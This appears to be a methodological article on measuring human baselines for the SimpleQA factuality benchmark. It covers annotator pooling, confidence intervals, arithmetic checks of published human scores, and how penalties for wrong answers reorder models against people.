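### An invented example with three annotators

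None of these studies offered an "I don't know" option of the kind a SimpleQA baseline needs, and abstention changes how the methods behave. In this invented example, three annotators answer the same 200 questions from memory:

| | Correct | Incorrect | "I don't know" | Correct given attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 24 (12.0%) | 16 (8.0%) | 160 (80.0%) | 60.0% |
| Annotator B | 10 (5.0%) | 70 (35.0%) | 120 (60.0%) | 12.5% |
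| Annotator C | 2 (1.0%) | 2 (1.0%) | 196 (98.0%) | 50.0% |
| All answers pooled | 36 (6.0%) | 88 (14.7%) | 476 (79.3%) | 29.0% |

Annotator A knows a fair amount and is usually right when answering, B guesses a lot and is usually wrong, and C hardly answers anything. The pooled row resembles none of them. Its error rate mostly reflects B, who gave 70 of the 88 wrong answers.

Because all three annotators were asked the same number of questions, pooling their answers gives the same correct, incorrect and abstention rates as averaging their individual rates. The same is true of a penalty score. With one point off for each wrong answer, the annotators score 4, −30 and 0 points out of a hundred, and the group scores −8.7 either way.

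Correct given attempted is a ratio, so pooling the annotators' answers before dividing can give a different result from averaging their individual ratios. Pooling gives 36 right answers out of 124 attempts, or 29.0%, while the mean of the three individual ratios is 40.8%. The pooled figure is the chance that an answer from this group is right, and it depends mostly on B, who made 80 of the attempts. The mean gives Annotator C's four attempts as much weight as B's 80, so one more right answer from C would have raised it by more than eight points. An annotator who abstained on everything would have no ratio to include in the mean. The pooled ratio is therefore the safer headline figure, with the individual ratios reported beside it.

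**Credit if anyone is right.** Under this rule, the group gets a question right if at least one member does. The score depends on how much the annotators' knowledge overlaps. It would be 12% if A knew every answer that B and C knew, and 18% if no two of them knew the same answer. Both figures are at least twice the annotators' average score.

The score also grows with the size of the group. If each person independently knew 5% of the answers, three people would score 14% under this rule, ten would score 40% and 25 would score 72%. Real people's knowledge overlaps, so the score would grow more slowly, but a researcher could still raise "human performance" by recruiting more people. The rule also doesn't define an error rate, since it is unclear how to count a question that one person gets right and another gets wrong. The rule might describe a quiz team whose members always recognise the right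 answer when they hear it.

If the group answers by majority vote and "I don't know" counts as a vote, the group abstains on at least 156 of the 200 questions, because at most 44 can have two attempts. It can get at most 12 questions (6%) right, because at least two people would have to know the same answer, and it might get none. In HEART-Bench, by contrast, majority voting raised the human score.

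Dropping the abstentions and voting among the remaining answers is no better. On many questions, only one person answered, so when that person was B, a wrong guess would become the group's answer.

The mean of individual scores avoids these problems and is the natural comparison for a model that answers alone. With more than a handful of people, the median is also worth reporting, because one trivia enthusiast can raise the mean of a small group.

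### How precise the average is

A group's correct rate would change if the researcher repeated the study with other people or other questions. When n people all answer the same m questions, the variance of the mean has three parts:

variance of the mean = V(people)/n + V(questions)/m + V(interaction)/(n × m)

V(people) measures how much people differ in overall knowledge, and V(questions) measures how much questions differ in difficulty. V(interaction) covers effects specific to one person and one question, such as a football fan remembering Wout Weghorst, as well as luck. The standard error is the square root of the total.

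As the formula shows, the 600 answers in the invented example are not independent, because they come from only three people. Treating them as independent is a common shortcut, but it is badly wrong here. It gives a standard error of 1.0 point and a 95% interval of about 4% to 8%.

A better estimate uses the individual correct rates of 12%, 5% and 1%. Their standard deviation is 5.6 points, and dividing it by the square root of 3 gives a standard error of 3.2 points. This covers the first and third terms of the formula, since a person's score reflects both their general knowledge and their luck with these questions. A 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way, rather than the usual 1.96, because three scores give only a rough estimate of how much people vary. The interval runs from below zero to almost 20%. A researcher can report these results for the three people tested but can't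 use them to describe a population.

Uncertainty about the questions adds little to the standard error in this case. The exact amount depends on which questions the annotators had in common, but the total standard error can't exceed about 3.5 points. If the annotators had answered every question in the benchmark, and the claim were only about that benchmark, uncertainty about the questions would add nothing.

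Peng and colleagues handled both sources of uncertainty with a bootstrap. They drew 10,000 samples from their data, choosing annotators and questions at random with replacement, and recalculated the mean each time. Their 95% interval for the human score runs from 74.8% to 86.3%. The method also works for ratios and for designs in which people answer different questions.

However, resampling gives too narrow an interval when there are very few annotators, because it can only reuse their scores. In the invented example, resampling the three annotators gives an interval of 1% to 12%, which is the range from the worst score to the best. Even HEART-Bench's interval is probably a little too narrow. Applied to the published range and mean of its four individual scores, the method used above gives an interval of at least 6.5 points each way, without allowing for the choice of questions. The published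 interval does allow for that choice, but extends only 6.0 points down and 5.5 points up.

The formula also helps to decide how many people to recruit. If 60 people varied as much as the three in the example, their standard error would be about 0.7 points. If the difficulty of the questions has a standard deviation of 10 points, a sample of 260 questions would contribute another 0.6, and the 95% interval would extend about 1.9 points each way. Doubling the number of people would only narrow this to about 1.6, because the error from the questions would stay the same. After that, it is better to add questions than people.

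The spread between people may be quite different in a real baseline, and a pilot with about ten annotators would give a first estimate of it. The error rate needs its own calculation. In the example, the individual error rates of 8%, 35% and 1% have a standard error of 10.4 points, about three times that of the correct rates. A baseline large enough to measure the correct rate may therefore be too small to measure the error rate.

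Whatever average a researcher chooses, the publication should list every annotator's correct, error and abstention rates, as the table above does. A list of 60 people fits on a page. Readers can use it to check whether one reckless guesser produced most of the errors, apply a different penalty, or calculate the standard error if the researcher left it out. A file of every answer and its grade, with annotators anonymized, would also let readers regrade the answers by other rules and estimate how much the questions contribute to the uncertainty.

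## Finding and checking published human scores

Researchers should check for a published baseline before running a new one. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a closed-book human score for SimpleQA or SimpleQA Verified. The image version, *SimpleVQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also appears to lack one, since its main results cover 18 models and no people. The only closely related benchmark with a closed-book human score is a version about videos.

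Human scores are easy to miss because they are often in an appendix or a single row of a table. The abstract of the video benchmark's paper gives the best model's score but no human score. It helps to search the full text for "human", "annotators" and "closed-book", read the supplementary material, and compare versions of the same paper.

### The closest match

Cao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Video SimpleQA*, ask short factual questions about clips from Wikimedia Commons. For example, a clip shows a dance, and the question is which national rugby team is known for performing it before international matches (New Zealand's). They gave 200 of the 1,504 questions to five people under two conditions, with and without outside resources such as the internet and textbooks. The results, in percent, use the same measures as SimpleQA:

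| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct given attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, closed-book | 59.0 | 18.5 | 22.5 | 76.1 | 66.5 |
| People, open-book | 87.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| o3 | 66.3 | 33.6 | 0.1 | 66.4 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2 | 34.3 | 4.5 | 64.1 | 62.6 |
| GPT-4o | 47.7 | 45.9 | 6.4 | 51.0 | 49.3 |

On the F-score, people working from memory tied with OpenAI's o3, the best of the 33 models tested. But o3 answered almost every question and got a third of the questions wrong, while people abstained on more than a fifth and made far fewer mistakes.

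Cao and colleagues don't discuss this tie. They compare the models only with the open-book human score and conclude that models fall well short of human expertise. But the people who earned that score could use the internet, while the models in the main results could not. The paper includes a fairer open-book comparison, in which an automated pipeline searched Google and Wikipedia and added what it found to the question. That raised o3's F-score only to 69.0, about 22 points below the open-book human score. GPT-4o picked the search terms, though, so a model that could run its own searches might do better.

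The overall tie also hides large differences between topics:

| Topic | People, closed-book (F-score) | o3 (F-score) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| Nature | 52.8 | 71.3 |
| Science | 54.2 | 63.5 |
| Society and culture | 80.6 | 68.8 |

The 59% doesn't indicate how well people would do on SimpleQA. Part of the difficulty is recognising what the video shows, and the facts needed after that are often well known. One question requires identifying a film's director from a clip, then the director's country, then that country's first Chief Justice, John Jay, whom many Americans have heard of.

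People can also reach the right answer without knowing every step. In one case, o3 mistook one karate routine for another but still correctly answered "Japan", because both routines come from there. On questions with four steps, o3's F-score was 78.5 for the final answer but only 74.9 for the first step. This kind of luck rarely helps on SimpleQA, where o3 scores only 49.4%.

Several choices in the study could have affected the human score. Cao and colleagues don't give the instructions, so it is unclear whether people knew the penalty for a wrong answer. They also don't say whether the same people answered a question from memory before using the internet or the other way round. Memory should come first.

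o3 graded all the answers, including its own. Cao and colleagues tried five graders on the answers of five models and found that the scores changed but the ranking did not. This is reassuring for comparisons between models, but the test did not include people's answers, and a gap of 0.2 points could easily reverse under another grader. The grading rules also count hedged answers such as "I think, although I'm not sure" as incorrect, so a grader that applied them literally would penalise a person who gave the right answer but admitted some doubt.

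### Two versions, two human scores

Cao and colleagues had released an earlier version of the paper in March 2025, with 2,030 questions that were mostly simpler in structure. It describes the human test in almost the same words: five people, 200 questions and the same two conditions. The scores are very different (in percent):

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| People, closed-book: correct | 25.0 | 59.0 |
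| People, closed-book: incorrect | 13.3 | 18.5 |
| People, closed-book: not attempted | 61.7 | 22.5 |
| People, closed-book: F-score | 36.1 | 66.5 |
| People, open-book: F-score | 74.8 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4o: F-score | 53.7 | 49.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet: F-score | 41.7 | 34.0 |
| Best model: F-score | 54.4 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 66.3 (o3) |

In the first version, 15 of the 41 models had a higher F-score than people working from memory. In the second version, no model did, although the models were newer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both did worse on the new questions, while people's F-score rose by 30 points.

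People attempted twice as many questions in the second test, and the share of their attempts that were right rose from 65% to 76%. Extra guesses would normally lower that share, so greater willingness to guess can't easily explain the higher human score. The new questions may be easier for people, or the second group may have known more. The grader also changed, from GPT-4o to o3. The papers don't give enough detail to separate these explanations, so anyone who cites the human score on Video SimpleQA has to say which version it comes from.

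### Checking the arithmetic

Published percentages can show how many answers they are based on. If the researchers graded 200 answers, each one is worth half a percentage point, so the rate could be 13.0% or 13.5% but not the 13.3% in the 2025 version.

Five people answering 200 questions each would give 1,000 answers, but that doesn't fit the published rates either. Every rate would then be exact to one decimal place, so the three rates would add up to exactly 100%. The open-book rates in the 2025 version are 66.7%, 11.7% and 21.7%, which add up to 100.1%.

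Sixty answers fit perfectly. Fifteen right, 8 wrong and 37 not attempted give the three closed-book rates, and 40, 7 and 13 give the open-book ones. The F-scores for the four topics even show how the 60 answers were divided. With 15 questions per topic, the F-score is twice the number of right answers divided by 15 plus the number of attempts:

| Topic | Right | Attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
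| Engineering | 4 | 6 | 8/21 = 38.1% |
| Nature | 3 | 5 | 6/20 = 30.0% |
| Science | 3 | 6 | 6/21 = 28.6% |
| Society and culture | 5 | 6 | 10/21 = 47.6% |

All four match the published scores, and the totals are the required 15 right answers and 23 attempts. The same method reconstructs the open-book results. The first human score therefore almost certainly comes from 60 graded answers, not the 200 questions the paper describes. Five people may have answered 12 questions each, but this is a guess. With so few answers, the 95% interval for the closed-book correct rate runs from about 16% to 37%, even before allowing for differences between people.

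The 2026 figures pass the same check. All six rates are multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be with 200 grades. With 1,000 separate grades, the chance of this would be about one in 600. So each question probably received one grade per condition. Either each person answered 40 questions, which makes 59% an ordinary average, or all five answered every question and the researchers merged their answers, which makes it a team score. In HEART-Bench, the choice between a team score and an average changed the human result by ten points.

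The check also raises a question about *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long documents and one of the few benchmarks with a published human abstention rate. Three people answered each of 60 questions using a packet of relevant evidence, and *RECON* describes the score as their majority vote. They reached 63.0% accuracy with 11.8% abstention. But 60 majority votes can give 61.7% or 63.3%, not 63.0%, and neither 60 votes nor 180 individual answers can give 11.8%. The figures may still be right if, for example, the researchers gave partial credit or weighted the questions. A reader who wants to reuse them would need to find out how they were calculated.

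### Human scores from other kinds of test

Some better-known human scores measure something close to factual recall, but under conditions that make them unsuitable as a stand-in for SimpleQA.

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) asks questions that invite common misconceptions. A human participant answered truthfully 94% of the time, compared with 58% for the best model at the time. A reply such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so someone who knew nothing could score 100% by giving it every time. The participant's answers were both truthful and informative 87% of the time. Avoiding these misconceptions requires much less specialised knowledge than naming the winner of an engineering award.

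The SelfAware benchmark mixes ordinary questions with ones that have no known answer. People identified the unanswerable ones with an F1 score of 84.9%, compared with 75.5% for GPT-4. HumbleBench uses multiple-choice questions about images. When "none of the above" was the right answer, people chose it more often than the models did. Both results measure how well people notice faults in the question or its options. On SimpleQA, every question has an answer, so the annotator has to notice when they don't know it.

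BrowseComp and its Korean counterpart, K-BrowseComp, come closer to offering an "I don't know" option because people could give up on a question. They could also search the web, so both tests are open-book. On BrowseComp, people gave up on 70.8% of 1,255 questions, and 86.4% of the answers they did give matched the reference. They therefore got about 25% of all questions right and 4% wrong. On K-BrowseComp, they got 9 questions right and 7 wrong, and left 44 unanswered.

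The two groups left almost the same share of questions unanswered, but only 56% of the attempts on K-BrowseComp were right. With 16 attempts, much of the difference in accuracy could be luck. Still, the comparison shows why an abstention rate alone is weak evidence of how well people judge their own knowledge.

Quiz data can also help predict where people and models will differ. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025) compared models with people's correct rates on Japanese buzzer-quiz questions. Relative to people, models had more trouble when the answer was a number or had no Wikipedia entry of its own. About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, so people's disadvantage might be smaller on those questions. But quiz writers choose facts that a good player could know, and SimpleQA's question writers had no reason to do that.

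A closed-book test can mainly measure reasoning rather than memory. In *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026), ten graduate students answered visual reasoning questions without external tools, AI assistants, search engines or the internet. The same rules would suit a SimpleQA baseline, but these questions require reasoning about an image, so banning search lowers scores much less than it would on SimpleQA. The researchers also gave each student questions in their area of strength, which probably raised the average.

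### Ten questions for a published baseline

Problems like these are common. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Kevin Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines using a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting them. It concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably, even though claims of "super-human" performance are frequent. The review's data are public.

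That checklist is for AI evaluations in general, and STREAM (ChemBio) covers chemical and biological ones. A closed-book factual test also needs questions about look-ups and abstention. The table below applies ten questions to the 2026 version of Video SimpleQA and to *PsycheMME* (2026), a benchmark about understanding social situations in videos. *PsycheMME*'s human results are unusually easy to check, though it doesn't test factual recall.

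| Question | Video SimpleQA, 2026 | PsycheMME |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | Five participants, not described | Five annotators, not described in the test protocol |
| Who answered which questions? | Unclear; probably one grade per question | All five answered the same 300 |
| How did the researchers choose the questions? | A sample of 200 from 1,504 | A random sample covering all eight skills tested |
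| What outside help was allowed, and how was this enforced? | None in the closed-book condition; no safeguards described | The protocol has no rule on this |
| Could people abstain, and did they know the cost of a wrong answer? | They could abstain; no cost given | Everyone gave an answer to every question |
| Who graded the answers? | o3, also the best model tested | The protocol says only that answers were compared with the reference answers |
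| How did the researchers combine people's results? | Not stated | They pooled all 1,500 answers and also averaged over skills |
| Are individual scores and all three rates available? | All three rates, but no individual scores | Individual scores, but only right and wrong |
| How precise is the score? | No interval; at least 7 points either way | No interval, but readers can estimate one |
| Which model scores are comparable? | Closed-book people with models that have no search | Models' scores on the same 300 questions |

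The first question is easy to get wrong for Video SimpleQA. The supplementary material lists the education and English proficiency of 40 annotators who helped build the benchmark, but the paper doesn't show whether the five people who took the test were among them.

The two baselines have almost opposite strengths. Video SimpleQA separates mistakes from abstentions and states whether people had outside help, which a factuality baseline has to do. *PsycheMME* shows what each person scored:

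| Annotator | Correct out of 300 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 260 | 86.67% |
| B | 253 | 84.33% |
| C | 259 | 86.33% |
| D | 254 | 84.67% |
| E | 253 | 84.33% |

The counts add up to 1,279 out of 1,500, or 85.27%, which matches the published average. The scores are so close together that differences between people add only about 1.4 points of uncertainty in each direction. The choice of questions adds more, but calculating how much would require the individual answers. Averaging over the eight skills instead gives 84.82%, so the averaging method makes little difference.

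Researchers can fix some gaps after publication. If Cao and colleagues released each person's answers and grades, readers could see who answered what, recalculate the average and have another model regrade the answers. But if nobody told the participants how a wrong answer would affect their score, no later analysis can recover how they would have answered with a stated penalty.

A baseline can fail one or two of the ten questions and still be useful. The questions about outside help and abstention matter most for a factuality score, because a few look-ups or an unstated penalty can change the result severalfold.

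### Agreement rates that look like human scores

Benchmark papers contain other percentages that involve people answering questions, and these are sometimes listed in a "human" column. The clearest example is the 94% on Steel.dev's SimpleQA page, which appears to come from the answer-key check. Comparing models with this figure is also unfair to the models, because OpenAI tested them without browsing.

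Besides the conflicting scores for o3, the page says GPT-4.5-preview leads with 62.5%, which would put people more than 30 points ahead of the best model instead of slightly behind it. It also lists the evaluation method as "exact match", although a language model grades SimpleQA answers.

Ko and colleagues report an "inter-annotator agreement" of 77.48% for KoSimpleQA, which could also be mistaken for a human score. They collected 1,501 draft questions and dropped 338 after comparing answers from different crowdsourcing platforms, so 77.48% is the share of drafts that remained. Experts then removed another 226. Copying the figure into a leaderboard would present the share of questions kept as human accuracy, and would count questions that are not in the final benchmark.

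The supplementary material for Video SimpleQA has a column of agreement rates for the 40 people who helped to build it. These range from 86.5% to 94.5%, far above the 59.0% that people scored from memory.

Harris and colleagues avoid confusing the quality of the benchmark with human performance by running two separate exercises on their public health questions. In one, pairs of experts reviewed 150 questions to estimate how many were invalid or ambiguous, and the whole group settled any disagreements. In the other, people answered questions to provide the human baseline, although this exercise was open-book.

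When a human score has no source, a reader can look for the same number in the original paper and see what it counts.

### "Simple" does not mean easy

Wei and colleagues call SimpleQA simple to run, because its questions and answers are short, and say they designed it to be challenging for leading models. They don't mean that anybody could answer the questions, although the name suggests this, and descriptions of the benchmark as a set of "straightforward questions", as on Steel.dev's page, reinforce that impression.

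The examples in Wei and colleagues' paper show the difference clearly. Besides the questions about the award, the television station and the linguist's wife, they include one that asks for the day, month and year in which Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified Gold. Even a devoted fan might not know the answer, which is 23 October 2018.

An article that calls SimpleQA's questions easy for people should give either a measured human score or real examples. Readers can quickly check the examples by searching the public question file. If an article illustrates SimpleQA with the capital of France and that question is not in the file, its claim is about a different and much easier test. One or two easy questions from the file would not show that the whole test is easy, since a writer can pick them from more than 4,000. A random sample of 20 would give a fairer impression, and readers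 can try answering those questions from memory before looking at the key.

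## Reading model scores against the human baseline

A model that gets 40% of SimpleQA's questions right looks poor against a perfect score but very good against people, who would probably recall a few percent of the answers. Neither comparison shows whether a user can trust the model's answers, because both ignore whether it answered the other 60% wrongly or declined to answer.

### What the correct rate leaves out

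The model may have answered "I don't know" to all of that 60%, so that every answer it did give was right, or it may have given a wrong answer every time. Two models that Haas and colleagues tested on SimpleQA Verified in 2025 differed in this way. GPT-4o got 34.4% of the questions right and 62.6% wrong. Claude Opus 4 got 19.2% right and 16.3% wrong, and abstained on most of the questions. Someone who relied on the answers without checking them would have met nearly four times as many false ones from GPT-4o.

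A human correct rate doesn't show how often a model is wrong. If people get 5% right and a model gets 40%, the model recalls far more of these facts than they do, but it may still be wrong more often than it is right. Its error rate on SimpleQA also doesn't predict how often it will be wrong in ordinary use, because most users probably ask about better-known things.

Nobody knows how high a model could score on SimpleQA from memory alone, but the ceiling may be below 100%. Some of the reference answers are wrong, and a model may never learn a fact that appears on only one or two obscure pages. In a post about their hallucination paper, Kalai and colleagues say that some models reach nearly 100% on "simplistic" tests like SimpleQA, though a table in the same post shows two OpenAI models at 22% and 24%. They probably mean models that can search, since Haas and colleagues also found near-perfect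 results with tools.

Of the 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest correct rate, 10.2% each. If ordinary adults average about 5%, all 13 models beat them. Comparing models with ordinary adults therefore shows that 10% isn't a terrible score, but it doesn't separate good models from mediocre ones. It would also be odd to call Flash Lite "superhuman" when it gave a wrong answer to 74% of the questions.

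### Why "eight times human level" is a bad summary

Dividing the model's score by the human score gives a number that sounds precise and mostly reflects small changes in the denominator. For a model that gets 40% right:

| Human correct rate | Model's score as a multiple of it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 times | 39 points |
| 2% | 20 times | 38 points |
| 5% | 8 times | 35 points |
| 8% | 5 times | 32 points |

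The multiple changes eightfold over this range, while the gap hardly changes. A range like this is realistic. With 60 annotators and 260 questions, the 95% interval calculated earlier was about 1.9 points either way. A measured human score of 5% could therefore reflect a true score anywhere from 3.1% to 6.9%, and the model's score would be between 6 and 13 times the human score. If 3% of the annotators secretly looked everything up, the measured human score would be 7.6% and the multiple would drop from 8 to about 5, even though the model and the honest annotators performed just as well as before.

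Averaging each person's multiple makes the comparison more misleading. The three invented annotators from the grading example know 12%, 5% and 1% of the answers, and the model's score is 6.7 times their average. If a researcher instead calculates a multiple for each annotator and averages those, the result is 17, mainly because of the annotator who knows only 1%.

"Percentage of human level" is the same ratio in another form. It works acceptably on a reading test where people score 90% and a model scores 81%, because changing the human score by a point or two barely changes the result. On SimpleQA it would give 800%. A company could also raise its model's percentage by recruiting people who know less for the human baseline.

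Ratios of error rates have the same weakness. The third annotator almost never answered and so got only 1% of the questions wrong, which makes a model that gets 26% wrong look "26 times as unreliable". It is better to report both rates for the model and the humans, and to give the gaps in percentage points. The share of annotators the model outscored is also useful if each person answered enough questions.

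### Current scores and the prompts behind them

In September 2025, Haas and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.3% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, the highest rate they reported. It answered 43.6% incorrectly and abstained on 1.1%. They ran every model with its standard settings and no tools.

Epoch AI's current scores on the same benchmark come from the guessing-game prompt it has used since 27 August 2026, so they are best compared with the scores of people who also had to guess.

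Artificial Analysis does nearly the opposite with AA-Omniscience. According to Jackson and colleagues, it tells the model in the prompt to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, but it doesn't state the scoring penalty of 1. Models have improved quickly on this test. GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest correct rate in the 2025 paper, 39%. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 67.2% for Claude Fable 5.1 on the same version of the benchmark.

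That version had 6,000 questions. In October 2026, a new version with 3,000 replaced it, and Artificial Analysis warns in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that scores on the two are not directly comparable. The company publishes the correct rate, the net score and its own kind of hallucination rate, from which readers can calculate the error rate. On the old version, Fable 5.1 failed to answer 32.8% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was 72.6%, which means it gave wrong answers to 72.6% of those questions, or 23.8% of all questions.

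For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the new version, Artificial Analysis gives a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Writing C for the correct rate and I for the error rate, both in percent:

C − I = 54 and I = 0.11 × (100 − C)

Solving these gives C of about 59 and I of about 5. The same kind of arithmetic fills in the rest of this table (in percent, except the net score; the rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding):

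| Model | Version and year | Correct | Incorrect | Partly correct or not attempted | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | v1, 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | v1, 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | v1, 2026 | 65.4 | 22.0 | 12.6 | 43.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1, 2026 | 67.2 | 23.8 | 9.0 | 43.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1, 2026 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1, 2026 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 |

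Fable 5.1 has the same net score as Fable 5 because it gives more correct answers but equally many more wrong ones. Anthropic described much the same tradeoff between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but has the highest net score because it is so rarely wrong.

The Fable 5.1 scores also include output from other models. Artificial Analysis tested it with Anthropic's default fallback, which sends requests that trigger a safety filter to one of two Claude Opus models. The fallback produced about 4% of the output across all of Artificial Analysis's main tests in September. Its effect on a factual quiz is probably small, but annotators in a human baseline aren't allowed to pass questions to someone else.

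None of these figures has a human counterpart, and the invented averages for SimpleQA couldn't serve as one. AA-Omniscience covers 42 topics, and Jackson and colleagues designed it so that only an expert in the field would know the answers. Test-takers have to give, for example, the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, or the type of error JavaScript throws for `delete super.prop`. Most adults would know almost none of the answers, so the sensible human group would be specialists who each answer the questions from their own topic.

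### How the penalty changes the order

For SimpleQA itself, Kalai and colleagues give all three rates for two OpenAI models of 2025. They answered the same benchmark with nearly the same correct rate, and behaved very differently when they didn't know. Here they are beside the average of the three invented annotators (in percent):

| | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
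| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| People (invented) | 6.0 | 14.7 | 79.3 |

Who did best depends on what a wrong answer costs. The next table scores each of them at four penalties, along with a respondent who says "I don't know" to everything:

| Penalty | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | People (invented) | Never answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 | 6 | 0 |
| 1/3 | −1 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
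| 1 | −51 | −4 | −8.7 | 0 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 | −38 | 0 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini ranks first and people rank last. At a penalty of 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini leads and o4-mini is far behind the other two. At a penalty of 3, people are ahead of both models, although they know about a quarter as many answers.

The exact point at which two respondents change places comes from setting their scores equal:

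p = (difference in correct rates) / (difference in error rates)

People overtake gpt-5-thinking-mini when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds (22 − 6.0) / (26 − 14.7), or about 1.4. They overtake o4-mini at a much lower penalty, 0.3. gpt-5-thinking-mini overtakes o4-mini at 0.04, so even a tiny penalty removes o4-mini's lead.

At penalties of 1 and 3, a respondent who never answers scores higher than o4-mini, gpt-5-thinking-mini and the people. Jackson and colleagues found that a model that abstained on everything would have come fourth of the 36 they tested. They call this a limitation of the metric, but one that rarely matters in practice, since even their most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. A negative score means that the respondent's answers did more harm than good overall at that penalty. The break-even penalty is the correct rate divided by the error rate, which is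 0.3 for o4-mini, 0.4 for the people and 0.8 for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

The lower rows of the table apply a penalty of 3, although nobody answered with that penalty in mind. A respondent who had known about it and followed the threshold rule would have withheld the doubtful answers. The rows therefore fairly show what these answers would be worth to a user who weighs mistakes that heavily. To find out who performs best under a penalty of 3, a researcher has to state the penalty and run the test again.

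The human baseline is also fragile, because with only three annotators, one person who guesses often can change whether the model or the humans lead at a penalty of 1. One annotator gave 70 of the 88 wrong answers. Without that person, the group's average would be 6.5% correct and 4.5% incorrect, and humans would lead at a penalty of 1 as well, with 2 points to gpt-5-thinking-mini's −4. The crossover would fall from a penalty of 1.4 to 0.7.

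A formula without an explicit penalty still involves this choice, but less visibly. On the F-score, gpt-5-thinking-mini comes first with 29.7, followed by o4-mini with 24.1 and people with 9.9. Artificial Analysis includes the correct rate and the hallucination rate separately in its overall Intelligence Index, and gives the correct rate twice the weight. Applied to the SimpleQA figures and scaled to 100, its formula would give gpt-5-thinking-mini 37, the people 32 and o4-mini 16. Someone who never answered would get 33, just above the people, because their hallucination rate would be zero.

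Kalai and colleagues argue that errors are worse than abstentions, which seems right for nearly any use. How much worse depends on the use, so no benchmark can settle it. A wrong answer does little harm when a user wants a lead to follow up, but a great deal when a pharmacist wants a dose. A reader with a particular use in mind can pick the row that fits it if the publisher reports both rates.

### The same comparison with current models

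The latest AA-Omniscience rates allow a rough repeat. The human column still comes from the invented SimpleQA group, so this shows how the arithmetic behaves with stronger models and is no evidence about real people:

| Penalty | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | People (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 | 6 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 | −8.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 | −38 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 | −126 |

Fable 5.1 has the highest score only when the penalty for a wrong answer is no more than about 0.5. It stays ahead of the human baseline until the penalty reaches 8 or 9, where rounding in the published figures makes the order uncertain.

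Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher than the invented group under any penalty for wrong answers, because it gets more right (59% against 6%) and fewer wrong (5% against 14.7%). A lead on both rates is a much stronger result than a lead on any single score, because it doesn't depend on the choice of penalty, so it is worth checking for first. Neither 2025 model has such a lead over the invented group, since both made more mistakes than the people did.

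If annotators answered only when nearly certain, their error rate might be 1%, and they would then outscore Gemini 4 Carbon too at some very high penalty for wrong answers. With 6% right and 1% wrong, they would overtake it at a penalty of about 15.

### Plotting people and models together

IBM faced this problem when it built Watson, a question-answering system for the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) plots the attempt rate (the share of clues answered) on the horizontal axis and correct given attempted (the share of those answers that were right) on the vertical axis. Each dot shows how the human winner of one past game performed.

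Jeopardy! winners typically answered between 40% and 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered 62% of the clues on average and got 92% of those right.

*Jeopardy!* players have to beat two opponents to the buzzer, so 40% to 50% is the share of clues a winner got to answer. They probably knew quite a few more. The clues are also meant for good quiz players, which SimpleQA's questions are not. So the IBM figures don't belong on a SimpleQA chart, but the chart itself transfers well. Some of the models from Haas and colleagues and the three invented annotators would have these positions (in percent):

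| | Attempt rate | Correct given attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5 | 94.6 | 53.8 |
| o4-mini | 96.5 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 40.4 | 42.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5 | 54.1 |
| Annotator A (invented) | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Annotator B (invented) | 40.0 | 12.5 |
| Annotator C (invented) | 2.0 | 50.0 |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 are at almost the same height, so an answer from either was about equally likely to be right. GPT-5 is far to the right because it answered nearly three times as many questions. A single score can hide such differences. On the F-score, Opus 4 gets 28.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gets 28.2, although Flash attempted 96.9% of the questions and was right on only 28.7% of its attempts.

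A horizontal line shows what a penalty does. If A is the attempt rate and r is correct given attempted, the score is

A × [r − p(1 − r)]

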